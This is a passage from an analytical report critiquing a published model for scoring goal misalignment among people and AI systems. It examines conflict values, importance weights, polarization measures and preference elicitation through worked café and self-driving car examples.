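The score doubles from one end of the table to the other although nobody has changed position. The choice of conflict values can also determine whether conflict appears to rise or fall. Suppose the middle group disappears and ten of its members join each side, leaving a 50/50 split with a score of 0.51 (2,500 of the 4,950 pairs). If all differences count fully, the score has fallen from 0.65. If neighbouring groups have a conflict value of 0.5, it has risen from 0.48. The score stays the same at a value of about 0.56, so an analyst who chose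 0.5 and another who chose 0.6 would disagree about the direction of change. An analyst who reports a trend should check whether a small change in the conflict values would reverse it.

The graded score also has a history outside AI. *Information as Distinctions* (2013) traces it from the statistician Corrado Gini, who set the distance between any two different things at 1, to C. R. Rao, who allowed other distances in 1982. Eguchi defines the resulting measure, Rao's quadratic entropy, as the expected dissimilarity between two species drawn independently from a community. Replacing species with goals and dissimilarity with conflict value gives the issue score, except that Rao's index allows the same individual to be drawn twice. For the refunds, Rao's index gives 0.64 and 0.48, while the issue score gives 0.65 and 0.48.

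Greenberg used a similar method in 1956. He gave every pair of languages a resemblance between 0 and 1, then subtracted from 1 the average resemblance between the languages of two randomly chosen speakers. A resemblance of 0.7 is therefore equivalent to a conflict value of 0.3.

*Entropy and Diversity* (2020) uses a graph to describe the case in the last column of the table. The graph has a dot for each goal and a line between any two goals that are compatible, so a flexible goal has many lines. Each goal also counts as compatible with itself. The score is the chance that two agents hold incompatible goals. Civico deals with a related problem in linguistics by adjusting Greenberg's index for people who speak several languages, since two neighbours with different mother tongues may still be able to talk.

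With graded conflict, (k − 1)/k is no longer the right maximum. If low and high refunds conflict by 1, and each conflicts with middle refunds by 0.5, the highest possible score in a large population is 0.50, reached when half the population is at each end. Dividing by 0.67 would rescale this worst case to about 0.75 instead of 1. Rescaling a graded score therefore requires finding the maximum for that particular table of conflict values. Eguchi studies the same problem for ecosystems, comparing an observed community with the most diverse one that local conditions allow. More than one mix of species may reach the same maximum.

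### Choosing the conflict values

Desmet et al. write in *Linguistic Diversity and Redistribution* that one advantage of studying languages is that their dissimilarity is relatively easy to quantify. Differences between goals are harder to quantify, and the misalignment model doesn't include a procedure for comparing goals.

One option is to ask people who know the subject to score the conflict. In their shopping example, Kierans and colleagues judged the conflict over household goods to be 0.9 between the customer and the recommender system, 0.5 between the customer and the retailer, and 0.3 between the retailer and the recommender system. The average is 0.57 before weighting. If someone else scored the first pair 0.6 instead of 0.9, the average would fall to 0.47. With only three pairs, each judgement counts for a third of the average, so it is worth having several people score the pairs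 independently and reporting how much their scores differ.

Researchers can also use judgement to account for goals they haven't recorded. In another case study, an autonomous vehicle meets an unexpected pedestrian, and both want to avoid a collision. A goal never conflicts with itself in the model, so the conflict value should be 0. Kierans and colleagues nevertheless simulate some conflict because the vehicle and the pedestrian may want to avoid the collision in different ways. That is plausible, but it would be clearer to record those different ways as the goals. For example, the vehicle might aim to brake in its lane while the pedestrian wants it to swerve.

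When positions lie on a scale, the analyst can score the conflict between any two as the distance between them divided by the length of the scale. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues suggest something like this for stances on a spectrum, where treating all differences as equal makes no sense. On a five-point scale, neighbouring positions would score 0.25 and opposite ends 1. This assumes that every step matters equally. Squaring the distances gives small differences less weight. It would reduce the conflict between neighbouring refund positions from 0.5 to 0.25, and the issue score from 0.48 to 0.40. Eguchi notes that with squared distances, Rao's index equals twice the variance, the usual statistical measure of spread.

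But the distance between two goals doesn't always match how much they conflict. The goal of getting a refund within two weeks doesn't conflict with another customer's goal of getting one within a week, since a refund on day five satisfies both. Goals that look identical can also conflict. Ruth and Dennis both want Saturday off, but one of them has to open the café. An analyst who records both goals as "Saturday off" will get a conflict value of 0. The analyst should instead record "Ruth has Saturday off" and "Dennis has Saturday off", which conflict completely.

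These examples suggest a third method, which is to ask whether any available outcome would satisfy both agents. It also works for partial conflict. If four of the café analyst's ten complaints have no response that would satisfy both Dennis and the assistant's instructions, the conflict value is 0.4. Someone else can repeat the exercise and argue about individual complaints, which is much harder to do with a number that an expert produced from experience. However, the result depends on which outcomes are available. If the owners hire someone to work on Saturdays, their conflict value drops to 0, although neither owner has changed what they want.

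### Probability, degree and direction

A conflict value of 0.4 might mean that two goals are completely incompatible in four cases out of ten, or that they always conflict, but only mildly. Kierans and colleagues use both readings. They define the value as a probability, but then say that it allows for "varying degrees of conflict", and their list of assumptions describes a range from completely compatible to completely incompatible.

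The score is calculated the same way whether the conflict values are probabilities or degrees, but its meaning differs. If the values are probabilities, an issue score of 0.48 is the chance that two randomly chosen agents will have incompatible goals. If they are degrees, it is the average intensity of conflict, and intermediate values such as 0.5 need a definition. Degrees also make it easy to count the same thing twice. An analyst may give the quarrel over store credit a low value because nobody minds much, and then reduce it again with a low importance weight. Probabilities are safer where the analyst can count cases, as with the complaints. Where only a rough judgement is possible, the analyst should describe what 0, 0.5 and 1 would look like on that issue before anyone assigns a value.

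Kierans and colleagues also assume that conflict is symmetric, meaning that two agents' goals obstruct each other equally, but the obstruction is often unequal. Suppose the assistant aims to send every customer a daily offer, and a customer wants an empty inbox. The emails thwart the customer's goal, but deleting them unread doesn't stop the assistant from sending them. An analyst might score the obstruction at 0.8 for the customer's goal and 0.2 for the assistant's.

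Treating conflict within a pair as symmetric does not distort the issue score, because the formula counts each pair in both orders, so 0.8 and 0.2 contribute as much as 0.5 and 0.5. But it loses the information about who is obstructing whom, so an analyst who wants to decide which agent should change should keep both numbers.

### One outcast or eight mild disagreements

Very different situations can also have the same average conflict across pairs. Suppose the café has eight staff, and seven want to start at six in the morning. The other can't start before eight because of childcare, and everyone has to start together. Seven of the 28 pairs are in total conflict, so the issue score is 0.25. Now suppose they each want different background music, and every pair is in mild conflict, at 0.25. The issue score is again 0.25.

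| | Starting time | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Issue score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pairs in total conflict | 7 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Highest average conflict for one person | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Lowest average conflict for one person | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The owners could probably ignore the music or let people take turns, but someone may lose their job over the starting time. Two more figures are enough to tell these cases apart: the share of pairs whose conflict value is above a high threshold, such as 0.8, and the average conflict for the worst-placed agent. Both are calculated from the same conflict values as the score, so they require no extra data.

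### Polarization

The pair count also ranks ten equal camps with mutually exclusive goals as worse than two, at 0.90 against 0.50. That ranking is correct for measuring how often two agents will disagree. But if the worry is that a population will break into hostile blocs, two large camps seem more dangerous than ten small ones.

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed a measure of polarization in 1994 that captures this concern. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, explain its two ingredients. A person feels *alienation* from people in other groups, which grows with the distance between their positions, and *identification* with their own group, which grows with its size. The antagonism that one person feels towards another is the product of the two. Written with each camp's share of the population, the measure is:

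polarization = sum of a^(1 + α) × b × distance, over every two camps in both orders

Here a is the share of the camp that feels the antagonism and b is the share of the camp that it is directed at. The exponent α sets how much identification matters. When α is 0, group size adds nothing to anyone's antagonism, and the formula is the same as Rao's index. With α = 1 and all distances equal to 1, each of two equal camps contributes 0.5² × 0.5, or 0.125, for a total of 0.25. Each of ten equal camps contributes 0.1² × 0.9, for a total of 0.09. (Equal distances are a simplification, because Esteban and Ray place people on a line, where ten camps can't all be equally far apart.)

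The two measures can also move in opposite directions when people compromise. Suppose half the café's customers think a bad coffee deserves no refund, a quarter want 90% of the price back and a quarter want all of it. The two smaller groups then agree on 95%. If conflict is the difference between the refunds people want, Rao's index falls slightly, from 0.488 to 0.475, because the two groups have settled their small dispute. Polarization with α = 1 rises from 0.18 to 0.24, because the customers who want a refund now form one bloc as large as the one opposing them. Esteban and Ray's first axiom requires polarization to rise in cases like this, where two small, nearby groups merge at their midpoint, far from a larger group. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol show that the axiom rules out α = 0, so no measure that ignores group size can satisfy it.

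Crespo and Raventós-Pujol also criticise the original measure. Esteban and Ray assumed that individuals are infinitely divisible, so that a group could be smaller than one person. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol show that this assumption excludes many measures that otherwise satisfy all the axioms, and that the remaining measures rank some societies in counter-intuitive ways. Their version also lets a researcher drop one axiom and keep the rest. For example, if antagonism stops growing once people are far enough apart, a researcher can drop the second axiom, which requires each extra step of distance to matter at least as much as the last. This flexibility is useful, but it makes a polarization figure hard to interpret unless the analyst reports the exponent and how distance enters the formula.

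Polarization can't replace the issue score, because very different populations can also have the same polarization. The figures below are for large populations in which all goals are mutually exclusive.

| Population | Fractionalization | Rescaled, as in contention | Effective number of camps | Polarization (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal camps | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Ten equal camps | 0.90 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.09 |
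| 90% against 10% | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

A population that almost entirely agrees has the same polarization as one where almost any two people disagree. Fractionalization easily distinguishes these cases, so an analyst worried about blocs should report both measures. Which measure better predicts actual disputes is an empirical question.

Identification also needs a new justification when some agents are AI systems. Esteban and Ray had people in mind, who may become bolder when they know many others are on their side. Forty copies of a refund assistant may share a goal, but that alone is no reason to think any of them will pursue it harder. Unless there is evidence that they do, the analyst should apply the polarization measure only to the people.

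## Weighting each issue by how much the parties care

If every conflict counts in full, the Brexit referendum and the photograph of the dress have similar contention scores among people who took a side: 1.00 for Brexit and 0.88 for the dress. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues considered distinguishing the two by *conviction*, meaning how strongly people hold their opinions. But people can be very sure about the colour of a dress, so the researchers also proposed *importance*, loosely defined here as an issue's impact on the world.

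Users of iSideWith, the political quiz website, supplied the importance ratings, which were plotted against contention for 52 questions. Gun control, abortion and the Affordable Care Act scored high on both. Users disagreed about incentives for trucks to run on alternative fuels but didn't think the question mattered much. Federal protection of national parks had the lowest contention of the 52, at 0.26, and users rated it somewhat important.

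The plot keeps contention and importance as separate numbers. Multiplying them would give the same score, 0.18, to an issue with a contention of 0.9 and an importance of 0.2 and to one with a contention of 0.2 and an importance of 0.9. The first may be a loud argument about something minor, while the second may be a small minority's dispute over something everyone considers vital. Averaging importance across the parties also hides who cares about each issue. The 2025 misalignment model addresses this second problem by giving each agent its own weight for each issue, but the first problem remains because the model still multiplies.

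### Multiplying conflict by two weights

Kierans and colleagues combine the two agents' weights by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

weighted conflict = conflict value × √(first agent's weight × second agent's weight)

Suppose Dennis has a weight of 0.8 for the milk supplier, while Ruth and the assistant each have a weight of 0.2. Ruth and Dennis conflict completely, so their weighted conflict is 1 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4. Dennis and the assistant also get 0.4, and Ruth and the assistant get 0 because they agree. The issue score falls from 0.67 to 0.27. In the shopping example, the customer has a weight of 0.6 for household goods, the retailer has 0.7 and the recommender system has 1.0. These weights reduce the score for household goods from 0.57 to 0.42.

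Kierans and colleagues give four reasons for using the geometric mean. The first two are that it captures a "middle ground" between the two weights and that the square root keeps the result on the same scale as the weights, but the arithmetic mean also does both. The third is that it is less sensitive to extreme values, but this is true only of high values. If one agent's weight is 1 and the other's drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the geometric mean falls from 0.32 to 0.10, while the arithmetic mean falls only from 0.55 to 0.505.

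The remaining reason does distinguish the two means, because the geometric mean reduces the score when one agent cares a lot and the other cares little. Whether this is desirable depends on what the score is for.

A weight of 0 has the largest effect. Kierans and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone who held one particular goal gave the issue no weight, and they write that this "effectively eliminates misalignment" in that area. This is correct when there are only two goals, because every conflict then involves someone who doesn't care about the issue. But with four equally common and mutually exclusive goals, the holders of the other three still conflict with one another. In a large population, the formula then gives about 0.38, half of the original 0.75.

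### When the AI system doesn't care

Suppose the café's assistant books the daily delivery and prefers the 4 a.m. slot because it costs a few pence less. A neighbour who sleeps above the loading bay wants the lorry to come after 7 a.m. There is one delivery a day, so the conflict value is 1. The neighbour's weight is 1, but the assistant's might be 0.01 because it has only a few pence at stake. The table shows the weighted conflict under three ways of combining the weights.

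| Assistant's weight | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The lorry wakes the neighbour every night in all four rows, but under the geometric mean, the conflict score shrinks as the assistant cares less, and it reaches 0 when the assistant's weight is 0.

The geometric mean makes more sense for estimating how serious a quarrel is likely to be. If Dennis cares about farm milk and Ruth hardly minds, she will probably let him have it. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) describes preference intensity this way, with people who care deeply about an issue more likely to act on their opinion and people who are mostly indifferent more likely to compromise. A dispute that needs two committed sides should therefore get a low score when one side cares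 little.

But the assistant doesn't compromise. Its instructions don't mention the neighbour, so a saving of a few pence is enough to decide the booking. The geometric mean is a poor measure of harm when, as here, one party damages something it doesn't care about.

It also gives vendors an easy way to improve their scores. If a vendor persuades the analyst that its product has a weight of 0.01 rather than 1 on every issue, the product's weighted conflict with every person falls by 90%, with no change in the product's behavior.

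Low weights also kept the overall score low in the autonomous vehicle case study, for almost every mix of vehicles and pedestrians. Kierans and colleagues gave the pedestrian a weight of 0.99 for avoiding a collision with the vehicle, and no more than 0.15 for any of the other seven issues, such as red lights and speed. The vehicle's weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.50. Even if every issue has a conflict value of 1, the weighted conflict is 0.70 for hitting a pedestrian and between 0.05 and 0.24 for the other issues. Kierans and colleagues confirmed that the weights were responsible for the low scores by repeating the calculation with every weight set to 1.

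### Counting harm to the party that cares

One could fix this by giving "no goal" a conflict value above 0, as Kierans and colleagues suggest for cases of persuasion. However, they also treat an agent with zero weight as having no goal. If an agent without a goal has a weight of 0, the geometric mean multiplies the new conflict value by 0, so the result is still 0. The analyst could give every agent a minimum weight, but then the choice of minimum determines the result. For the neighbour and an indifferent assistant, a minimum of 0.01 gives 0.10 and a minimum of 0.1 gives 0.32.

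A better option is to use only the weight of the party whose goal suffers. The 4 a.m. delivery completely obstructs the neighbour's goal, and the neighbour's weight is 1, so the harm to the neighbour is 1. A daytime delivery would obstruct the assistant's goal just as completely, but the assistant's weight is 0.01, so the harm to the assistant is 0.01. Keeping the two numbers separate shows which party the conflict harms more. Averaging them gives 0.505, the same result as using the arithmetic mean of the two weights, and loses most of this benefit.

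This method works when the assistant has a goal but gives it no weight, as long as the analyst keeps the goal on record. The method fails if the assistant has no goal at all, for example if it picks delivery slots at random. The conflict value is then 0 by default, whatever the weight. To handle this case, the analyst has to change both the weighting rule and the conflict value for "no goal".

| Rule | Goal with a weight of 0.01 | Goal with a weight of 0 | No goal |
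|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean, "no goal" conflicts by 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbour's weight only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neighbour's weight only, "no goal" conflicts by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A conflict value of 1 for "no goal" would be too high for an assistant that picks at random, since some of its deliveries would arrive after seven. If a third of them came too early, a value of 0.33 would be reasonable. The analyst should also set such values only where an agent without a goal can still get in the way. The waiter with no view on milk can't, so his value should stay at 0.

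If only the affected party's weight is used, a customer who cares intensely about what strangers drink would count as badly harmed by everyone who orders a coffee the customer disapproves of. The geometric mean discounts this complaint because the strangers don't care what the customer thinks. Before choosing a formula, the analyst has to answer the moral question of whether preferences about other people's coffee belong in the record at all.

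I think the geometric mean is reasonable for people who can give way to one another, and the affected party's weight is better for people whom an AI system might harm. An analyst who uses both should report them separately, because the geometric mean estimates how serious a dispute is and the affected party's weight estimates the amount of harm.

### Free weights and fixed budgets

Kierans and colleagues let an agent in their model give every issue a weight of 1, because people can care strongly about many things at once. They rejected *normalising*, which would make each agent's weights add up to 1, because the scores then depended more on the number of issues than on the agents' priorities.

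If two agents conflict completely on every issue and care about all the issues equally, then with two issues each normalised weight is 0.5, and the average weighted conflict is 0.5. With ten issues, each weight is 0.1 and the average is 0.1, although the agents are just as opposed. The average falls because the calculation divides by the number of issues twice, once when normalising the weights and once when averaging. Adding up the weighted conflicts instead of averaging them gives 1 in both cases, so this problem can be fixed while keeping the weights normalised.

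Adding up the geometric means still gives a lower total when priorities differ. If Ruth gives milk a weight of 0.9 and complaints 0.1, and Dennis does the reverse, each issue has a geometric mean of 0.3. Even if they conflict completely on both issues, the total is only 0.6. The lower total may be fair, since each could give way on the issue that matters more to the other.

Normalising is useful mainly because it limits exaggeration. Suppose Dennis doubles all his weights, from 0.4 to 0.8. His priorities and his normalised weights stay the same, but if the geometric mean uses unnormalised weights, every conflict he is involved in counts for 41% more. He might double them deliberately if he knows the score will influence the choice of supplier, or he might simply be more emphatic than Ruth.

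However, normalising assumes that everyone cares equally in total. A customer who slightly prefers farm milk and is indifferent to everything else would get a weight of 1 for milk, the same as someone prepared to boycott the café over it. A recommender system with only one objective would also get a weight of 1 for it, however weakly it pursued that objective.

Both options face the problem of comparing intensity between people. Cavaillé and colleagues point out that respondents don't all mean the same thing by "extremely important". If Dennis gives an issue a weight of 0.8 and Ruth gives it 0.4, Dennis may care more about it, or the two may just use the scale differently. Normalising the weights removes this uncertainty only by assumption.

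### Asking people how much they care

The analyst has to decide what "caring" means before choosing a method. A viewer of the dress photograph might feel certain about the colours but be unwilling to spend any money to defend that opinion. What people would give up seems more relevant to a measure of conflict than how certain they feel, and an analyst can ask about it in several ways.

| Method | What Ruth and Dennis would do | Main weakness |
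|---|---|---|
| Rating | Give each issue a number from 0 to 1 | They can rate everything highly |
| Ranking | Put the issues in order of importance | The order doesn't show how large the gaps are |
| Trade-off | Say how much extra they would pay for their preferred supplier | The answer depends on how much money they have |
| Quadratic voting | Divide a budget of credits among the issues | The weights depend on which issues are on the list |

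Cavaillé and colleagues compared ratings with quadratic voting in a survey of 3,551 US citizens in October 2018. All respondents gave their opinions on the same ten policies, including gun control, a border wall and the minimum wage. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of three methods. One group said how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy. A second group did the same and also rated how important each issue was to them personally. The third group had 100 credits to buy votes for or against the policies.

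The third group used a quadratic rule, so one vote on a policy took 1 credit, two took 4 and three took 9. Each extra vote on the same policy takes more credits than the last. A fifth vote takes another 9 credits, enough for three votes on a policy the respondent hasn't voted on yet. People can still express a strong preference, but only by giving up influence on other policies. A single question records both the person's goal, from the direction of the votes, and its weight, from their number.

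To test which answers reflected how much people cared, the researchers gave respondents chances to act. Everyone had entered a lottery for $100 and could pledge part of any winnings to groups on either side of the gun control and immigration debates. Four months later, a smaller sample could write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also change how much money they gave to another participant. Most of them would approve of some of that participant's earlier donations and object to others.

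Quadratic voting predicted this behaviour best overall. It clearly beat the simple strength scale at predicting donations. On the later tasks, its estimated relationship with behaviour was at least twice as strong as the simple scale's, though the smaller sample made those estimates less certain. Adding an importance rating seemed to help a little, but the improvement over the simple scale wasn't statistically significant for any of the six outcomes. In the later tasks, the researchers couldn't rule out that quadratic voting and the importance rating performed equally well.

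Quadratic voting's advantage seems to be that it separates people who give the same extreme answer on a rating scale. Most respondents strongly favoured equal pay for women and men, so the strength scale hardly distinguished between them. With quadratic voting, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes cast for equal pay. Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that partisan loyalty is one reason people cluster at the ends of rating scales, since they can claim strong support for a party's position without giving anything up.

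Quadratic voting has drawbacks too. It needed a 90-second explanatory video, and the researchers lost 10% of the data from the group that used it, compared with 4% from the others. Respondents may take shortcuts if they find it too demanding, or cut votes at random if their budget is too tight. Also, two people who each cast three votes don't necessarily care equally.

The fixed budget also makes a misalignment score depend on the number of issues again. Suppose the analyst divides votes by 10 to get a weight between 0 and 1. Someone who cares equally about every issue can cast seven votes on each of two issues, for weights of 0.7, but only three votes on each of ten issues, for weights of 0.3. Scores from quadratic voting are therefore comparable only between people who had the same list of issues and the same budget.

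For a café with two owners, the trade-off method is probably easier. The analyst could ask Dennis how much more the farm's milk would have to cost before he accepted the wholesaler. If he says 30% more, and Ruth says she would switch to the farm if its milk cost only 5% more, their answers are at least in the same unit.

It would be even easier to give a language model a description of what Ruth wants and ask it to estimate these amounts for her, but a model's estimates can contradict each other. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked for the most a person would pay for an item, and for the price change that would make the person indifferent between two offers. If a model estimates that someone would pay at most $500 for a direct flight and $350 for one with a stop, it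 should also estimate that a $150 discount would make up for the stop. Large inconsistencies of this kind remained even when the researchers averaged repeated answers.

Ford and colleagues tested whether the answers agreed with one another, not whether they matched what real people wanted, so even a consistent model could be wrong about Ruth. Rephrasing the question could also change the weights a model gives, so an analyst would do better to ask Ruth.

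### What it means for an AI system to care

AI systems need weights too, and the sources of those weights are harder to interpret. The driving case study took the vehicle's weights from a simulator's penalties, with 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.30 for running a red light. These weights reflect what the designers of a driving test considered important, but a vehicle's training could lead it to trade safety against speed quite differently.

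Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead infer the strength of a model's preferences from its choices. They repeatedly showed 23 language models two outcomes from a set of 500 and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options in case position affected the choice. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ². The probability that a language model chooses x over y is:

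P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two outcomes differ in average utility by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model picks the better one about 84% of the time. If they differ by 2, it does so about 98% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also applied the trade-off method to AI systems by calculating exchange rates between outcomes. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

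These utilities have no absolute size, though, because doubling every average and standard deviation leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. We can learn from the choices that a model's preference between two suppliers is stronger than its preference between two refund policies, but not whether either should have a weight of 0.8 on the scale used for Ruth and Dennis. A model can also choose very consistently while having little at stake, as the assistant does when it books the 4 a.m. slot every day to save a few pence.

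A forced choice also can't record indifference directly. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives from different countries with GPT-4o, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model appeared to value people from some countries more than others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer for every pair of countries. The paper averaged the ratings and didn't recalculate the exchange rates, so its results aren't directly comparable with the original rates.

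Developers train models to sound impartial, so the neutral answers could reflect that training. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny favouring any country when asked outright. The forced choices could then be picking up a tendency that still affects behaviour, rather than creating the preferences. In a misalignment score, the neutral answers imply a weight of 0 and the forced choices imply a weight above 0, and the geometric mean is most sensitive to that difference.

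Better tests of behaviour could help settle this. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They estimated the preferences of seven models from forced choices, and the estimates correctly predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each would fund.

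| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong instruction to do well against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" role against "skilled" role | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is statistically indistinguishable from chance. A lack of room to improve can't explain it, since a direct instruction improved the models' work. The models also took some account of consequences, because they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that a preference motivates a model in other settings. However, their experiment covers only the quality of short pieces of writing, and they cite work by Slama and colleagues that found models' preferences reflected in their advice about donations and in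 their refusals. A weight based on choices may therefore be useful for an assistant that gives advice but misleading for one that writes reports.

Researchers can account separately for some of the noise in AI models' choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines fifteen economic choice tests, because no single test can identify every part of a model's preferences. It assumes that a model is more likely to choose better options, but that some choices are random lapses. This helps distinguish a weak preference from an unreliable one, though it doesn't put models and people on a common scale.

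For the café's assistant, the analyst could run a more direct test by raising the wholesaler's price in a series of trial orders until the assistant switches to the farm. If it switches when the wholesaler costs 2% more, its preference is weak, and if it doesn't switch until the difference is 40%, its preference is strong. The owners can answer the same question, which makes the results roughly comparable, although Ruth and Dennis would be giving up their own money and the assistant would only be filling in an order. For the neighbour's sleep, the analyst doesn't need the assistant's weight if the purpose is to measure harm to people. Their own weights are enough, and people are much easier to ask.

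## Combining issues, and the conflicts an average hides

With conflict values and weights on record, the analyst can average over pairs of agents and then over issues. Kierans and colleagues use these formulas, where n is the number of agents:

issue score = (sum of the weighted conflicts of every two agents, in both orders) ÷ (n × (n − 1))

overall score = (sum of the issue scores) ÷ (number of issues)

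As before, a weighted conflict is the conflict value multiplied by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights. The shopping example has only three agents (a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system) and two issues (groceries and household goods), so it can be worked by hand.

| Pair | Groceries | Household goods | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08 | 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32 | 0.20 |
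| Customer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 1.0) = 0.09 | 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.9 × 1.0) = 0.09 | 0.3 × √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.25 | 0.17 |
| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.42** | **0.26** |

The bottom row matches the published scores. The paper doesn't give pair scores, but they can be calculated from the same numbers, and their average is also 0.26.

Two details in the paper could cause errors in a program that computes these scores. The conflict tables list each pair once, but the formula counts it in both orders, so adding up the listed pairs and dividing by n × (n − 1) would halve the household score to 0.21. The appendix also prints Pr(0), the probability of alignment, in a derivation where it should print Pr(1), the probability of misalignment. Following those steps as printed would give groceries a score of 0.81 and household goods 0.33,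 which reverses the example.

The overall score of 0.26 overstates the conflict over groceries and understates the conflict over household goods. The agents have almost no conflict over groceries, but over household goods the customer has a weighted conflict of 0.70 with the recommender system. That is one of six conflicts in the table, and it makes up 45% of the total. Averaging over pairs lowers the household goods figure to 0.42, because the retailer's conflicts are milder (the next section covers this step). Averaging over issues then lowers it to 0.26, because the same three agents have so little conflict over groceries.

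### The car and the pedestrian

The self-driving car example has only two agents but eight issues, so it isolates the effect of averaging over issues. The issues are the events that the CARLA driving simulator penalises, and any conflict is over how to avoid them.

Kierans and colleagues plot scores only for simulated crowds of 1,000 vehicles and pedestrians. The individual weights below are theirs, but the combined weights, and every score calculated from them in the rest of this section, are new calculations for this report.

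| Issue | Vehicle's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Running a red light | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Blocking the route | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Driving at the wrong speed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
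| Failing to yield | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| **Total** | | | **1.70** |

If the two conflict completely on all eight issues, each weighted conflict equals that issue's combined weight, and the pair score is 1.70 ÷ 8, or 0.21. If they conflict only over hitting a pedestrian, the pair score is 0.70 ÷ 8, or 0.09, the same as the score for groceries in the shopping example.

Now suppose the vehicle and the pedestrian agree about how to avoid hitting pedestrians but conflict completely on the other seven issues, which include red lights, speed and parked cars. The combined weights for those seven issues add up to 1.00, so the pair score is 0.12. This is higher than the score for a pair who conflict only over how to avoid hitting pedestrians.

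The pedestrian's own weights give the opposite ranking, since 0.99 for being hit is almost twice the 0.51 for everything else combined. With those weights, the score is 0.12 when the pedestrian and the vehicle conflict only over hitting a pedestrian, and 0.06 when they conflict over everything else. The geometric mean reverses the ranking because the vehicle's weights raise the combined weights on the minor issues. For red lights, the pedestrian's weight is 0.05 and the vehicle's is 0.30, which gives a combined weight of 0.12. So the choice between the geometric mean and the affected party's weight can change which of two situations looks worse, as well as how bad each one looks.

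### Padding the list and splitting issues

Low weights are one reason for the low scores in the car example, but the number of issues also affects the scores, even if nobody changes a weight. Suppose we add eight issues on which the vehicle and the pedestrian agree completely, such as not littering and not sounding the horn at night. The sum of weighted conflicts is still 1.70, but it is now divided by 16, so the score falls from 0.21 to 0.11 even though the road is just as dangerous.

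Importance weights, which are supposed to make trivial agreements count less than serious ones, don't stop conflict-free issues from lowering the average. A conflict-free issue adds 0 to the sum whatever its weight, and it adds 1 to the number of issues even if its weight is 0. A vendor can therefore lower the score by suggesting more conflict-free topics for the list.

An opponent of the vendor can raise the score by splitting the serious issues. Suppose the analyst replaces "hitting a pedestrian" with "hitting a pedestrian at a crossing" and "hitting a pedestrian elsewhere", each with the original issue's weight and complete conflict. The total rises to 2.40 over nine issues, and the score rises from 0.21 to 0.27. If hitting pedestrians is the only conflict, the same split raises the score from 0.09 to 0.16.

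The simulations by Kierans and colleagues don't reveal this problem because every issue had three mutually exclusive goals, assigned at random, with full weights. Each new issue was on average as contentious as the old ones, so in large populations the score settled at the same value whether there were one or five issues. They also changed the weights in a single issue in another simulation, and the effect on the overall score shrank as the number of issues grew. Kierans and colleagues take this as evidence of the model's "capability to balance multiple concerns", but it also means that the overall score can hide a serious conflict over one issue when there are many others.

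Statisticians have dealt with the same difficulty in composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one number. The standard guide, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), warns that including two indicators of the same thing gives that thing double weight. A high correlation suggests that two indicators measure the same thing, but doesn't prove it. In an index of how ready countries were for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. They might still measure different aspects of adopting technology, and someone has to judge that from what the indicators mean.

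For misalignment, the earlier test of whether people could settle the two parts separately still seems best. If the vehicle's braking software handles crossings and other roads in the same way, there is only one decision, so there should be one issue.

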